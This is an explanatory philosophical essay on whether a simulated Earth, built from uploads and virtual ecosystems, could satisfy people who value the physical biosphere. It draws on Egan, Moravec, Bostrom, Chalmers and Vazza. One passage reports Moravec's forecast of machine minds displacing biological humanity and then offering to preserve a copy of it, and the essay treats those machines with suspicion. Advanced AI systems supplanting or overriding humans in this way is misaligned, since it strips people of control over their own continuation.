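# Whether a simulated Earth could satisfy people who want to remain in the biosphere

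## The proposal and the people it is meant to satisfy

A simulated Earth would be a computer process detailed enough to contain people, their societies and the living things around them, all continuing and changing as the originals do now. Nobody can build one, but a few writers on the far future have suggested that humanity could outlast its physical home in roughly this way. Other people, called here "people who want to stay", want human life to continue in physical bodies within the Earth's biosphere, which means all the planet's living things and the air, water, soil and climate they depend on. The proposal raises the ethical questions of whether a simulation could give them what they care about and whether they should accept one if the alternative were catastrophe.

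Greg Egan's science fiction novel *Diaspora* (1997) contains a harsh version of the choice. It opens in 2975, when most of humanity is software, living in communities called polises that run on well-protected computers. The "fleshers", who still have biological bodies, live in enclaves on the Earth's surface. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Egan, Greg* describes them as the minority that "prefers to remain embodied in flesh upon Earth". Years later, an astronomer on the Moon works out that two neutron stars have collapsed together and that a burst of gamma rays will arrive within four days. Two polis citizens, Yatima and Inoshiro, go to a gathering of fleshers near the ruins of Atlanta and urge them to move into the polises, or at least to take shelter. Moving in means becoming an upload, a running computer model of a particular person's brain. In the novel, tiny machines produce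 uploads by taking the body apart and recording the brain as they go. Many fleshers grasp the danger too late or refuse, deciding, as Kirkus Reviews puts it, to "struggle on regardless". The burst wrecks the atmosphere and sets off a mass extinction, and over the next few years the citizens search for starving or suffocating survivors and offer to upload them.

The refusals do not clearly show what the fleshers think of simulated life. A hostile diplomat has stirred up the crowd, and many of the fleshers suspect that the visitors have come to trick or force them into the polises, so some refuse because they distrust the visitors, not because they are attached to flesh. The visitors are also not offering a copy of the Earth. Polis citizens live in virtual spaces of their own design and can think about 800 times as fast as fleshers, and the citizens of Yatima's polis mostly care about abstract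 mathematics. A flesher could turn down that life and still want a simulated Atlanta with the woods around it.

The novel also has a third kind of people, the gleisners, who are software minds in robot bodies. They insist on dealing with the physical universe at its own pace and live mostly in the asteroid belt. They have stayed in the physical world but left the biosphere, while people who want to remain in the biosphere are asking to stay in both.

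### Where the proposal comes from

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the idea much of its modern shape. *Pigs in Cyberspace* (Moravec, 1992) starts with a person in a virtual reality harness and removes the body in stages. Direct links to the nerves make first the harness and then the limbs and sense organs unnecessary. Life support sustains the brain, and when the brain begins to fail, electronic parts replace the failing tissue piece by piece until nothing biological remains. Moravec claims that thought and awareness continue, and that the personality survives as a pattern that can move between machines.

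Moravec doesn't expect an uploaded mind to stay human for long. Uploaded minds would compete with artificial ones for memory and computing time, and a mind that kept a simulated body would do badly. It would therefore shed the body, then replace its inner workings with purchased programs, and the result "could in no sense be considered any longer human". Ordinary humans return only at the end of the essay, in the occasional memories of vast machine minds. With enough effort, he says, such a mind could recall a past person in such detail that the person would be "as alive there as anywhere". He expects that our whole history would sooner or later run again many times, sometimes accurately and sometimes with artistic changes.

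Moravec's superminds replay what has already happened. That is a strange thing to offer people who want to stay in the biosphere, because they want human life to continue from the present.

He came closer to the proposal in 1995, in an interview with Charles Platt for *Wired*, excerpted in Elon University's database of predictions. He said that machines of the far future could trace atomic events backward and build a working copy of human society that left out nobody and nothing and was accurate "down to the atomic level". Preserving us this way would take very few of their resources. He added, apparently amused, that they could use data compression to remove redundant things that aren't important. If the aim is to keep a record of human civilization, most of the beetles in a forest are redundant, but somebody who wants the forest will disagree.

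In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) makes the bolder claim that if the brain as well as the body is absorbed into the simulation, some people "could survive total physical destruction" and find themselves alive in virtual worlds. He also gives a reason to think nothing real would be missing there. A simulation can run on any machine, with its data in any code, and its inhabitants will notice no difference. On his account, a process simulates a world if there is a way to decode it into views of that world. But a large enough lookup table can decode any process, even the ticking of a clock, into views of any world. He concludes that every process simulates every possible world, that physical existence has no special status, and that a world is as real as the conscious observers in it think it is.

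If Moravec's argument worked, people who want to stay would have few objections left, but there would also be no point in building a simulated Earth. Moravec accepts that on his view a running simulation and a printed book are both just ways of looking at a world that exists anyway, and that someone who runs a sealed simulation full of people in pain is not necessarily more wicked than a novelist with unhappy characters. By the same reasoning, the simulated people would exist whether or not anyone switched the computer on, and the destruction of the physical biosphere would be no great loss. Anyone who offers a simulation as a rescue has to hold that running it makes a difference, and so has to give up this particular argument that the simulation is real.

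The more recent version, Karnofsky's 2021 post *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* on his blog Cold Takes, is soberer. He asks what would happen if there were "digital people", computer simulations of specific persons in virtual environments, who react to virtual hunger and virtual weather just as the originals would. He assumes that they would be conscious and ought to have human rights. His companion *Digital People FAQ* sketches an early community of tens of thousands of uploads who take jobs, marry, raise children whose minds are blends of their parents', and write emails to the biological people they came from. They live among office buildings, apartments and parks. He thinks a fairly simple environment would do, and it would for his purpose, which is to work out how such people would change the economy and the long-run future. He isn't trying to save the biosphere, and the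 community he describes doesn't require a working ecosystem.

A proposal that might tempt people who want to stay would have to include more than Karnofsky's digital people or Moravec's replays. It would combine the completeness described in the *Wired* interview, including the beetles, with Karnofsky's picture of particular people who carry on with their lives. How much detail and what resources that would take is a separate problem.

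### Archives, backups and running simulations

The word "preserve" covers several different things here, and a promise to preserve the Earth in a computer could mean any of them.

An archive is a stored record, such as a family's photograph album of a childhood. An archive of the Earth might hold genomes, maps, films, dictionaries and even brain scans, but nothing in it would be alive or happen to anyone.

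A backup is a store from which someone could rebuild physical life. A seed bank does this for crops, since a farmer can sow the seeds and grow the crops again. A backup therefore needs information, somewhere to put the restored organisms, and somebody or something able to do the restoring. For example, a genome on a disk can't be used to restore an organism without a cell to put it in.

In a running simulation, things go on happening. Simulated people get older and quarrel, and simulated rivers flood.

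The same data can move between these roles. A running simulation becomes an archive if the operators stop the computer, and if they restart it, the inhabitants resume without noticing a gap (Moravec remarks that a thousand years on a passive storage medium may seem like no time at all). The simulation could also serve as a backup if it contained enough detail. One that contains only what its inhabitants would notice has no data on the inside of an unobserved beetle, so nobody could use it to recreate beetles.

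Anyone working from an archive also has to fill its gaps. In a passage quoted in The New Atlantis, the science writer Ed Regis describes Moravec's scheme for bringing back dead minds from whatever traces survive. The scheme might recover Isaac Newton, for example, from a copy of the *Principia* and the faint disturbances his spoken words left in the air. Regis admits this is a bit of a stretch. If the scheme produced anyone, that person would fit the evidence but might not be Newton, because many different people are consistent with one book.

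These differences matter a good deal to people who want to stay. A backup is meant to return them to the physical Earth after an interruption, and some of them might accept a long one. A running simulation with no way back would require them to give up the physical Earth for good. An archive would not satisfy a parent who wants her children to live, because children stored in it would not be living.

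### Being the same, and mattering for its own sake

Two more distinctions do a lot of work in arguments about simulated worlds.

Philosophers distinguish two meanings of "the same", qualitative identity and numerical identity. Two new bicycles off one production line may be exactly alike, which makes them qualitatively identical, but they are still two bicycles. The rusty bicycle in the shed is no longer much like the shiny one you got for your tenth birthday, but it is numerically identical to it, meaning that it is the same bicycle. When people hope to survive an operation, they hope for numerical identity. They want to be the one who wakes up, and they can accept some changes.

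An upload might be exactly like a person without being that person. The distinction is obvious in the *FAQ*'s sketch, where the biological original is still around and answers the upload's emails. Moravec's gradual replacement leaves no original behind, and neither does the method in *Diaspora*, which destroys the body as it records the brain. Whether the absence of an original changes who wakes up depends on theories of personal identity. Karnofsky asks whether a digital copy of him would be him and answers, "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much." That answer is reasonable in a forecast of how digital people would change the world, but a flesher with four days left has much more reason to care whether the upload would be them.

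The other distinction is between instrumental and final value. An umbrella has instrumental value because it keeps the rain off, and anything that does this equally well could replace it. A friendship may be useful too, but most people also value it for its own sake, which philosophers call final value. *Earth-Cosmos Binary* (Baum and Owe, 2022), a paper on what humanity should do with the accessible universe, reports an argument from Holt (2021) that appeals to both kinds of value. Holt argued that humanity should keep the Earth's biosphere even if we could live elsewhere, because keeping it is in our own interest and because it has great value of its own.

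Only the first of Holt's reasons, that the biosphere feeds and consoles people, has a straightforward engineering answer. A machine that feeds and consoles simulated people just as well would satisfy it. If the biosphere matters for its own sake, the engineer has to show that whatever makes it valuable still exists.

### What people who want to stay may value

"I want to stay on the Earth" can express at least five different concerns:

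1. Experiences of nature and ordinary life, such as cold water, birdsong or the walk to school. What counts here is how things seem to the person who has the experience.
2. Their own survival and their families'. They want to be there next year themselves, and they want their children to be there, as the same people and not as good likenesses.
3. Life among other living creatures. They want there to be a fox on the other side of the hedge, with a life of its own, as well as the sight and sound of one.
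4. The existence of this biosphere for its own sake, whether or not any human being is around to enjoy it. Ecocentrism is the view that ecosystems and the biosphere matter in this way.
5. The continuity of a culture with its place. A people wants to go on fishing this river and burying its dead on this hill, where its stories and place names belong.

One person may hold all of these at once and not know which of them makes her want to stay. A woman might fish an estuary where her grandparents fished. Suppose a perfect headset could give her the mornings on the water after developers had filled the estuary with concrete. If the offer doesn't appeal to her, she wants more than the experience. If the sea is rising and she would rather her children move inland than drown, she ranks their survival above the family's tie to the place, though the move may still break her heart. She might want herons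 near her and be content with herons on another coast, or even another planet. Or she might want *these* herons to go on nesting here after the last human has died, a wish that doesn't depend on her own survival.

A simulation could serve her very well on one of these counts and fail her completely on another, so it isn't useful to ask in general whether it would be good enough. The results can differ widely, as they do for Egan's character Orlando, one of the Atlanta fleshers. He ends up in a polis, so he has survived if a person can survive being uploaded, but his partner Liana is dead and the living Earth he knew is in ruins.

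Baum and Owe pose what they call the Difficult Question: given the chance to replace humans with something that is "in all morally relevant respects, superior", should anyone take it if every human would die as a result? They then ask the same question about all Earth-life, because someone who cared only about other species could find it just as troubling. Those who say no hold the preservation view, which allows humanity to change within limits but rules out its extinction. Uploading, on their account, blurs the line between preserving people and replacing them, and they set such cases aside. A simulated Earth raises that same difficulty for people, but the line is much clearer for the physical herons, at least if the move ends with the loss of the biosphere. Those herons will be dead, and whatever nests in the simulation will be something a computer is doing.

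### Satisfying, better than nothing, and permissible

A simulated Earth raises three separate questions: whether it satisfies the values on the list, whether it is better than extinction, and whether anyone may impose it. Showing that it is better than extinction would not show that people who want to stay ought to be content with it. Even if they ought to be, putting them in it could still be wrong.

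Much of the disagreement about simulated worlds arises because one side defends them as a second best while the other denies that they are a substitute. A substitute would leave nothing important missing, whereas a second best involves a real loss but is still better than the remaining options. A refugee camp is a second best for someone who has escaped a burning city. She is better off there than if she had died in the city, but the camp does not satisfy her wish to live at home.

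It seems safer to infer in the other direction, that a simulation satisfying every value on the list would be no worse than extinction. That is usually true, but the list only covers why people want to stay in the biosphere, and they also care about other things, such as not living under a tyrant. Karnofsky points out that whoever sets up a virtual environment could program it to return to an earlier state whenever certain things changed, such as who holds power. The estuary, the herons and the children might all be there, under a government that nobody could ever remove. He concludes that a world of digital people could be very good or very bad, depending on how it starts. A person could reasonably think that the worst of those worlds was worse than extinction, even if it satisfied every value on the list.

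Permission is also separate from satisfaction. A competent adult may refuse an operation that would save her life, and a surgeon who operates anyway wrongs her, even if she is later glad of it. Rescuers who lift an unconscious man out of a flooded house act rightly, but that doesn't show he will be happy where they take him. According to another extract kept by Elon University, Moravec says in the *Wired* interview that "progress is inflicted on people" in the same way as natural evolution. This may be accurate as history, but it doesn't show that the infliction is acceptable, because people who build machines, unlike evolution, can ask for permission.

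It also matters who is making the offer. Yatima and Inoshiro had no part in the collision of the neutron stars, and after the burst the citizens still only offered to upload the survivors. Moravec's forecast involves no outside disaster. Machine cyberspace spreads outward toward the Earth, and he tells Platt, in another passage from Elon University's collection, that he doubts humanity will last long under those conditions. The machines that might later keep a model of us are the same ones that end biological humanity, so they would be offering to rescue people from a danger they had created. The fleshers were wrong to suspect Yatima, but it would be sensible to suspect these machines.

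## What a simulated Earth would reproduce

If the people offering the simulation honestly promise to leave nothing out, they might mean either that nobody inside will ever miss anything or that everything will be there.

A simulation has observer-level fidelity if it is accurate enough for the simulated people to notice nothing wrong. It has process-level fidelity if it models the organisms and processes themselves, whether or not anyone is looking. For example, a simulation with only observer-level fidelity could leave a rotten log empty until a child rolls it over, and then add woodlice. One with process-level fidelity would simulate the woodlice eating the log even if nobody ever visited the wood.

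Process-level fidelity doesn't require perfection. The philosopher David Chalmers makes this point about brains in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously* (2024), responding to fellow philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's worry about how closely a simulation would have to match the timing of a brain's neurons. Chalmers replies that brains are noisy, and any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later than it did, so a simulation needs to be precise only down to the level of the noise. It might not do exactly what a given person would have done, but it would do something that a human being might have done. The same tolerance seems fair for a simulated heron, which is no worse a heron if it lands on a different stone from the one the physical heron would have chosen.

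### Leaving out what nobody sees

Most discussions of how much computing power a simulated Earth would need go back to *Are You Living In a Computer Simulation?* (Bostrom 2001, published in 2003). Bostrom wanted to show that an advanced civilization could simulate its ancestors many times over, because this would raise the possibility that we are simulated ourselves. He concedes that nobody could simulate the whole universe down to the quantum level, but he says a realistic simulation of human experience needs only enough detail to keep the simulated humans from noticing irregularities as they go about their normal lives. The program can leave out the microscopic structure of the Earth's interior and represent distant stars in highly compressed form. It may need to simulate large objects in inhabited areas continuously, but it can fill in microscopic things when somebody is about to look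 at them.

*The Simulation Argument FAQ* (Bostrom, 2025) compares the method to computer games that draw only what a player can see and invent new landscape as the player walks into it. The operator will know when to fill in detail, because the operator can read every simulated brain. If a mistake slips through anyway, Bostrom suggests editing the brains of the people who saw it, or going back a few seconds and running the scene again. He expects superintelligent AI to perfect such tricks.

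Bostrom's method is sensible for producing human experiences, but it removes most of what an ecocentrist would want the simulation to save. Most of what lives in a forest lives where people seldom look, such as in the soil, under the bark or high in the canopy. The herons in the estuary likewise depend on worms and snails in the mud. The method would simulate the herons while anyone was on the bank, but it would not need to simulate the life in the mud. If an ecologist dug for worms at the wrong moment and found none, the operator might correct the error by altering the ecologist's mind.

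Bostrom makes an exception for systems that people design to harness unobserved microscopic events and produce results that can be checked independently, such as computers. He thinks a simulation might have to represent these continuously. Brewers, bakers and sewage engineers use microbes in a similar way, and they would notice if the microbes stopped working. But the program could satisfy them with formulas, such as one for how fast dough rises, without simulating the microbes. More curious inhabitants would force the operator to add more formulas, but those formulas wouldn't necessarily create any organisms.

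People are harder to leave out. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel imagines a simulation of a single city, in which anyone who looks past the edge sees a false screen, and anyone who travels past it stops existing and later returns with false memories of the trip. Chalmers doubts this would work. If he comes home to New York with detailed memories of San Francisco, something must have generated them, and that seems to require a detailed model of San Francisco. Phone calls and video conferences with people elsewhere make the problem worse. A simulation that has to convince the residents of one modern city will therefore tend to expand to include most of the Earth's people.

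Operators face no similar pressure to include earthworms, because people don't communicate with them and remember almost nothing of what happens beneath a meadow. An operator who starts with observer-level fidelity could therefore end up including all of humanity but very little of the biosphere.

### What the microbes would cost

Bostrom's figures allow a rough estimate of how much computation an operator saves by leaving out the biosphere. He cites estimates of 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations a second for a human brain. If each brain needs 10¹⁶ and there are ten billion people (10¹⁰), somewhat more than are alive now, their brains would need 10²⁶ operations a second.

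The Earth also has something like 10³⁰ microbial cells. Suppose that simulating each one takes a million (10⁶) operations a second. Nobody has measured the real figure, but this one isn't generous, since a single bacterium contains a few million protein molecules. Simulating all the microbes would then take 10³⁶ operations a second, ten billion times as many as simulating all the people. On these assumptions, the microbes take more computation in total because there are a hundred billion billion of them for every brain, and one brain takes only as much computation as ten billion microbes.

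The ratio changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Assumption | People (operations a second) | Microbes (operations a second) | Microbes compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case: 10¹⁶ for a brain, 10⁶ for a cell | 10²⁶ | 10³⁶ | 10¹⁰ times |
| 10¹⁴ for a brain | 10²⁴ | 10³⁶ | 10¹² times |
| 10¹⁷ for a brain | 10²⁷ | 10³⁶ | 10⁹ times |
| 10³ for a cell | 10²⁶ | 10³³ | 10⁷ times |
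| 10⁹ for a cell | 10²⁶ | 10³⁹ | 10¹³ times |

The computation allowed for each cell is the least certain number here, but it would have to be absurdly low for the microbes to need no more computation than the people in the starting case. Each cell would be limited to one operation every 10,000 seconds, or just under three hours, in which time some bacteria can divide several times.

Bostrom estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take 10³² to 10³⁵ operations. Simulating one second of Earth's microbes would take 10³⁶, at least ten times as many.

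This doesn't make process-level fidelity impossible. Bostrom cites an estimate of 10⁴² operations a second for a computer with the mass of a large planet, which could simulate the microbes using a millionth of its capacity. He also mentions the engineer Eric Drexler's design for a processor that would perform 10²¹ instructions a second and be the size of a sugar cube, not counting its cooling and power supply. If an instruction is roughly equivalent to an operation and a sugar cube is a cubic centimetre, simulating the human brains would take about 100 litres of these processors, and simulating the microbes would take a cubic kilometre. The difference might not matter to someone with a planet-sized computer, but anyone short of computing power would have a strong reason to simulate the people without the microbes.

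An ecocentrist cares about ecosystems and need not care about each bacterium, just as someone can care about a river without caring about each molecule in it. As a compromise, a program might model every heron and oak as an individual and use population equations for the soil, which would take far less computation. Such a program might contain the soil or only reproduce its effects on the oaks, and which of these is true may depend on how much the equations leave out.

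### What the physics allows

The astrophysicist Franco Vazza of the University of Bologna has calculated much larger numbers. In *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe* (2025), he set out to show that a universe like ours could not contain a simulation of ours. He takes the most information that physics allows in a region of energy *E* and radius *R*, which is 2π*ER*/(ħ*c* ln 2) bits, where *c* is the speed of light and ħ is the reduced Planck constant. He then multiplies this by the minimum energy needed to erase one bit, *kT* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* is the temperature of the computer. He generously assumes that the computer runs at about 2.7 degrees above absolute zero, the temperature of the background radiation of space.

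By this estimate, simulating the whole Earth at the finest scale in physics would take 9.8 × 10⁷⁴ bits and about 2.6 × 10⁵² joules. That is the energy released by converting all the stars of a typical globular cluster into energy, and the simulation would need roughly as much again for every step forward in time.

Vazza also tries a coarser Earth. He lets the operator save on detail until simulated physicists would catch the difference. High-energy neutrinos, which are particles that can pass straight through the planet, set the limit, because detectors such as IceCube at the South Pole record them after the crossing. A grid that was too coarse anywhere along the way would clash with the data. The grid can therefore be no coarser than about 1.2 × 10⁻²¹ centimetres, and the Earth then takes 1.65 × 10⁵¹ bits. Loading the data would take only as much energy as the Sun gives off in two minutes.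 Running it is the problem. Even with a black hole as the computer, one simulated second would take between about one million and a hundred million years. (Vazza prints 14 million years for the lower figure, but the 4.2 × 10¹³ seconds he converts come to about 1.3 million.)

Vazza's simulated Earth requires so much computation mainly because it has to match what particle physicists observe, so these figures don't measure what a biosphere alone would require. He notes in a footnote that his grid seems safely finer than any process known to matter to biology. An atom is about ten trillion times wider than one of his grid cells. To follow neutrinos, he also has to advance the simulation in steps of 4 × 10⁻³² seconds, whereas chemists who simulate proteins usually take steps of around 10⁻¹⁵ seconds.

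Bostrom replies that critiques like Vazza's miss the point, because a simulation only has to appear real to the people inside. Edge and Brown (2026), who published a commentary on Vazza's paper in the same journal, go further in a post titled *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, arguing that a simulation has to reproduce experience, not physics. They say a wall has to be solid when someone walks into it, and "If you're not measuring atoms there are no atoms." The preprint *Astrophysical Constraints on the Simulation Hypothesis for This Universe from a Biological Point of View* also answers Vazza, with a model that computes events as observers require them.

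This may well succeed as a reply to Vazza. In the concluding remarks of the published version, he accepts that physics places no obvious limit on simulating one person's brain activity, with everything else a detailed hallucination. He thinks that a world shared by many people would quickly become too demanding to simulate once they started doing experiments, and Edge and Brown object that he asserts this without showing it. But their simulation saves computation by leaving out more of the biosphere, and a world with no atoms in it until somebody measures them would be very unlikely to appeal to people who want to stay.

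Vazza's method can't fill the gap either. He reduces the information in proportion to the area of the smallest grid cell. If the cells were as wide as an atom, his rule would give roughly 10²⁵ bits for the entire Earth, the same number that the physicist Michio Kaku, quoted in the same post, gives for modelling the atoms in a goldfish bowl. The requirements for a process-level biosphere must fall between those for the goldfish bowl and the globular cluster, and the published arguments don't narrow the range much further.

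### An argument about ecologies in May 2000

A few people had already argued about simulated ecologies on an email list in May 2000. Robert Bradbury, whose estimate for a planet-sized computer Bostrom used, started the discussion. In *Real vs. Simulated Ecologies*, Bradbury (2000) suggested that an advanced civilization might eventually move all its activity from the physical world into simulation. He added that superintelligences would have little interest in whether unconscious species were eliminated, since this is a process of the universe, like the birth and death of stars. He did worry about simulated conscious beings, and asked whether it would be moral to run them if they knew that someone might suspend or erase them at any point.

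Bradbury also hoped that a simulated ecology might be more efficient than a physical one. He asked whether breaking a virtual chemical bond could take less energy than breaking a real one, which he put at about 1.19 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules for a double bond between two carbon atoms. The minimum energy needed to erase one bit at room temperature is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. In principle, then, a program would use less energy if it erased fewer than about 400 bits for each virtual bond it broke.

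Billy Brown, another member of the list, agreed that such savings are possible. Brown wrote that every change in a virtual world has to be a change in real particles somewhere, because the virtual world has no independent existence. Simulating an event can take less energy than the event itself "because we discard all of the information we aren't interested in". A program can record that a bond has broken in far fewer than 400 bits, but that record will contain very little about how the rest of the molecule moved.

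Others looked for ways around this. One contributor to *Real vs. Simulated Ecologies* observed that a virtual computer could erase a bit without anything in the simulation getting hot, though the physical machine would still give off heat. Sandberg (2000) proposed swapping unwanted bits for zeros from a large reserve, which would delay physical erasure until the reserve ran out. Brown answered that engineers could use tricks like this on any computer, whether or not it ran a virtual world.

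Brown's point limits every version of the proposal. An operator can simulate a forest with less computation by discarding details they don't care about, or can keep everything and save no computation. Bradbury, who had little interest in unconscious species, would discard a great deal. An ecocentrist would want an operator with different interests, and some assurance that those interests wouldn't change when computing time became scarce.

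### What exists now

Present technology is a long way from any of this. In April 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of the wiring in one cubic millimetre of a mouse's visual cortex, with about 200,000 cells and half a billion connections. This map is an archive in the sense used earlier, since it doesn't do anything until someone turns it into a working model. Chalmers expects that replacing neurons with artificial parts may become possible in the coming decades, but an upload would still be far off even if a few neurons could be replaced.

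Scientists have built "digital twins" of the whole Earth, which are computer models that they update with measurements. The European Union's Destination Earth programme runs one for the climate. It divides the planet into cells a few kilometres across, so a small wood fits inside a single cell. Ecosystem models include living things, but only in groups. The Madingley model, which covers ecosystems worldwide, groups animals into cohorts of similar size and diet and does not represent species. These models are useful for predicting drought or the effects of hunting, but a cohort of medium-sized carnivores gives little basis for simulating the particular fox that someone wants on the other side of the hedge.

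### The storm that wets nobody

More computing power would solve some of these problems. It would not settle whether a perfect model of a forest would be a forest.

The philosopher John Searle pointed out in 1980 that nobody expects a computer simulation of a rainstorm to leave us drenched. He was arguing about minds, but the point is easier to accept for weather, where even a very good simulation makes nothing wet.

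A computer simulating the Earth would do more than produce pictures. Chalmers argues, against Godfrey-Smith, that a running simulation has genuine dynamics, because parts of the computer affect other parts in patterns that match those of the thing simulated. When simulated air cools and simulated rain falls, one physical state of the computer causes another. At some level of abstraction, the computer is organized like a storm, although it contains no rainwater.

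Whether that matters depends on what we want from the original. Chalmers uses the term "organizational invariant" for a property shared by everything with the same pattern of causes and effects, whatever its material. Being a calculator is the standard example, because anything that adds correctly is a calculator, whether it is built from brass wheels, from silicon chips or inside a video game. Being wet is not an organizational invariant, because it requires a liquid.

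Money is like the calculator in that a simulation could reproduce it. Most money already consists of entries in bank computers, and it works because people accept it in payment. Simulated people could pay each other with simulated coins, which would be money among them whatever they were worth outside the simulation.

Languages carry over too. Welsh depends on sounds or marks that speakers can tell apart and use with one another according to shared habits. A simulated community that used Welsh in all the old ways, made new jokes in it and taught it to children would keep the language going, provided there was somebody there to understand it.

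That proviso also applies to friendship. Two uploads could remember the same holidays, quarrel and forgive each other. This would be friendship if they had minds and an elaborate imitation otherwise. Whether they would have minds depends on whether consciousness is itself an organizational invariant.

Whether a simulated stomach digests food depends on what we mean by digestion. If we mean the chemical breakdown of starch and protein, it doesn't. If we mean whatever turns a meal into the strength to get up and walk, it might do that perfectly well for a simulated person eating a simulated potato. That person has no use for physical starch. Similarly, Searle is right that a simulated storm doesn't wet the room where the computer runs, but it can soak a person walking inside the simulation.

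Photosynthesis shows the limits of this reply. Simulated leaves can supply simulated deer with sugar and simulated people with oxygen, as far as those things matter inside the simulation. But they remove no carbon dioxide from the physical atmosphere and produce no oxygen that physical animals can breathe, and the computer running them needs electricity.

A forest contains some of each of these. Birches give way to oaks, and owls go hungry after a bad year for voles. These are patterns of cause and effect, and a good enough program would reproduce them, but without the wood, water and carbon. Researchers in artificial life disagree about whether the simulated trees would be alive. Some hold that life is a matter of organization, and others that it requires real chemistry and a body that maintains itself by taking in matter and energy. How much a process-level forest would offer an ecocentrist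 depends largely on what makes wild nature valuable. One who values the pattern would get a good deal from it, though one who values living wood may get nothing.

### Whether a virtual forest is real

Chalmers (2017) offers a more optimistic view in *The Virtual and the Real*. He defends "virtual digitalism", the view that virtual objects are real digital objects, against "virtual fictionalism", which treats them as fictions. On his first approximation, a virtual tree is a data structure in a computer. It exists because physical states of the computer make it up. It can have effects, such as blocking a virtual deer's path or making a user step aside, and it doesn't vanish when people stop believing in it. Someone who understands what it is need not be under any illusion.

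Chalmers develops the view in his book *Reality+* (2022), where he also argues that life in a virtual world can in principle be as good as life outside it. Champagne (2024) disagrees and compares him to a teenager who, on hearing about a film whose hero defends reality from an all-encompassing simulation, replied, "Who cares if it's real?" The comparison is a little unfair, since Chalmers cares whether virtual things are real and argues that they are.

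Chalmers claims that a virtual tree is a real object, but that doesn't make it a real tree. On his view, whether a virtual X is a real X depends on what being an X involves. A virtual calculator is a real calculator, because being a calculator is a matter of organization. A virtual cat is a real digital object, but it is not a real cat if a cat has to be an animal with flesh and a mother. By the same test, the simulation's money and language would be real money and language, but at least some of its forest would not be real forest. A person who wants to live among trees can therefore agree with Chalmers about everything in the computer and still say that there are no trees there.

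In an article for a general audience, Chalmers recommends that we stop calling physical reality "the real world" and instead contrast "the physical world" with digital and virtual ones, since all of them can be real. People who want to stay can adopt this vocabulary, because they asked for the physical world and don't need to call anything else unreal.

One of his critics, Juul (2019), accepts in *Virtual Reality* that the calculator is the heart of the argument, but replies that virtual reality always implements its source material selectively. Even the most detailed virtual car is the result of somebody's decisions about which features to include. Juul regards virtual reality as an art as much as a technology, and doesn't think it is becoming just like the real thing. His point about selection fits Bostrom's simulation very well, because somebody has decided that the inside of the log doesn't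 matter. Designers of a simulation with process-level fidelity would have far fewer choices to make, but they would still have to decide how finely to model a cell, and they could be wrong about what the cell needs.

Beisbart (2019), in *Virtual Realism*, considers the virtual cat by way of scientific simulations. He argues that if Chalmers is right about objects in virtual reality, the same realism ought to apply to objects in scientific simulations. That seems hard to resist, since both kinds of object are data structures that affect other data structures. But then a model that predicts next year's cod catch contains a real object corresponding to the cod, and nobody has proposed that we stop protecting cod for that reason. Chalmers could readily accept this conclusion, but it suggests that an object needs little to be real in this sense, and that most of what we want from cod depends on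 something else.

McDonnell and Wildman (2020) reject the realism altogether. They draw on the philosopher Kendall Walton, who compared fiction to children's games of make-believe. If the children agree that tree stumps are bears, each stump becomes a prop, an object they are supposed to imagine as a bear. McDonnell and Wildman think that images in a headset work in a similar way and that virtual events are therefore fictional. They argue that their account groups virtual reality with other representations and better describes the experience of using it. Chalmers's *The Virtual as the Digital* responds to all these critics with a fuller account of what digital objects and data structures are.

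Fictionalism is quite plausible for a person in a headset, who has a body elsewhere and can take the headset off, but it is a poor description of a simulated person, who has no other body. When she eats simulated bread, she isn't pretending to be fed, because without food her simulated body will weaken and she will be hungry (assuming she can feel anything). So the dispute over headsets doesn't transfer neatly to a simulated Earth, though fictionalism still applies in one respect. At observer level, the wood beyond the hill is a few lines of data that lead people to believe owls live there, and "prop" seems the right word for it.

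### If we were already simulated

There is a more ambitious argument, which tries to show that digital forests would be just as good as ours. It goes as follows:

1. If we are living in a simulation, our forests have been digital all along.
2. Finding this out would not make them less valuable than we had thought.
3. So a forest can be digital and still have all the value that we think our forests have.
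4. The forests of a well-made simulated Earth would differ from ours only in being digital.
5. So they would be no worse than ours.

The argument doesn't require anyone to believe that we live in a simulation. Bostrom gives the idea a "substantial probability" and prefers not to name a number, but someone who doubts it can still ask what our forests would be worth if it were true.

Chalmers's view supports the opening premise. He holds that if we are in a perfect simulation, most of our ordinary beliefs are true. On his view, there really are trees in the garden, and we have only learned something surprising about what trees fundamentally are. It also seems right, up to a point, that this discovery would not change their value. People did not value oaks less after physicists found that solid wood is mostly empty space.

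But the discovery would be harmless only if the simulation included the forests in full. Bostrom thinks that simulators could run far more simulations with the same resources if they simplified them, and that we are therefore unlikely to be in a comprehensive one. If he is right and we are simulated, the log in the unvisited wood is probably empty. An ecocentrist who learned this would have good reason to be upset, because most of what she thought the Earth contained would not exist. The claim that our forests would keep their value is therefore convincing for a process-level simulation but false for the simplified kind that Bostrom considers more likely.

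The claim that a simulated Earth's forests would differ from ours only in being digital cannot be true of a simulation with observer-level fidelity, which reproduces only what observers can detect. Such a simulation leaves out parts of the forest, so anyone who promotes it with this claim is crediting it with the value of a complete forest.

If both forests are complete, the argument does have some force against anyone who says that nothing digital could ever have the value of a forest. That person would have to say that our own woods might be worthless for all we know, and most people who love those woods will find that hard to believe.

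An ecocentrist could still defend a narrower position by analogy with a thought experiment by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. He imagined a planet with rivers of a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. If our own rivers had always contained that liquid, it would be what we meant by "water", but it doesn't follow that a tanker of it delivered here tomorrow would contain water. Similarly, the ecocentrist could say that she values the living world, whatever it turns out to be made of. If that world has always been digital, she values something digital, but if it is physical, a program in a data centre isn't what she values. Her opponent will ask why the material should matter in one case and not the other, and she needs an answer. She could say that she has never cared about the material as such, only about the living things that are already here.

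Even if she has no good answer, the argument shows only that the two forests would be equally good, not that anyone may exchange one for the other. Discovering that the Earth had always been digital would not harm the herons, but exchanging the Earth for a simulation would kill them. Similarly, suppose a couple learn that the hospital mixed up two babies fifteen years ago and that their daughter is biologically someone else's. They may well love her exactly as much as before, but the hospital still may not take her away and bring them another girl, even if the other girl is just as lovable.

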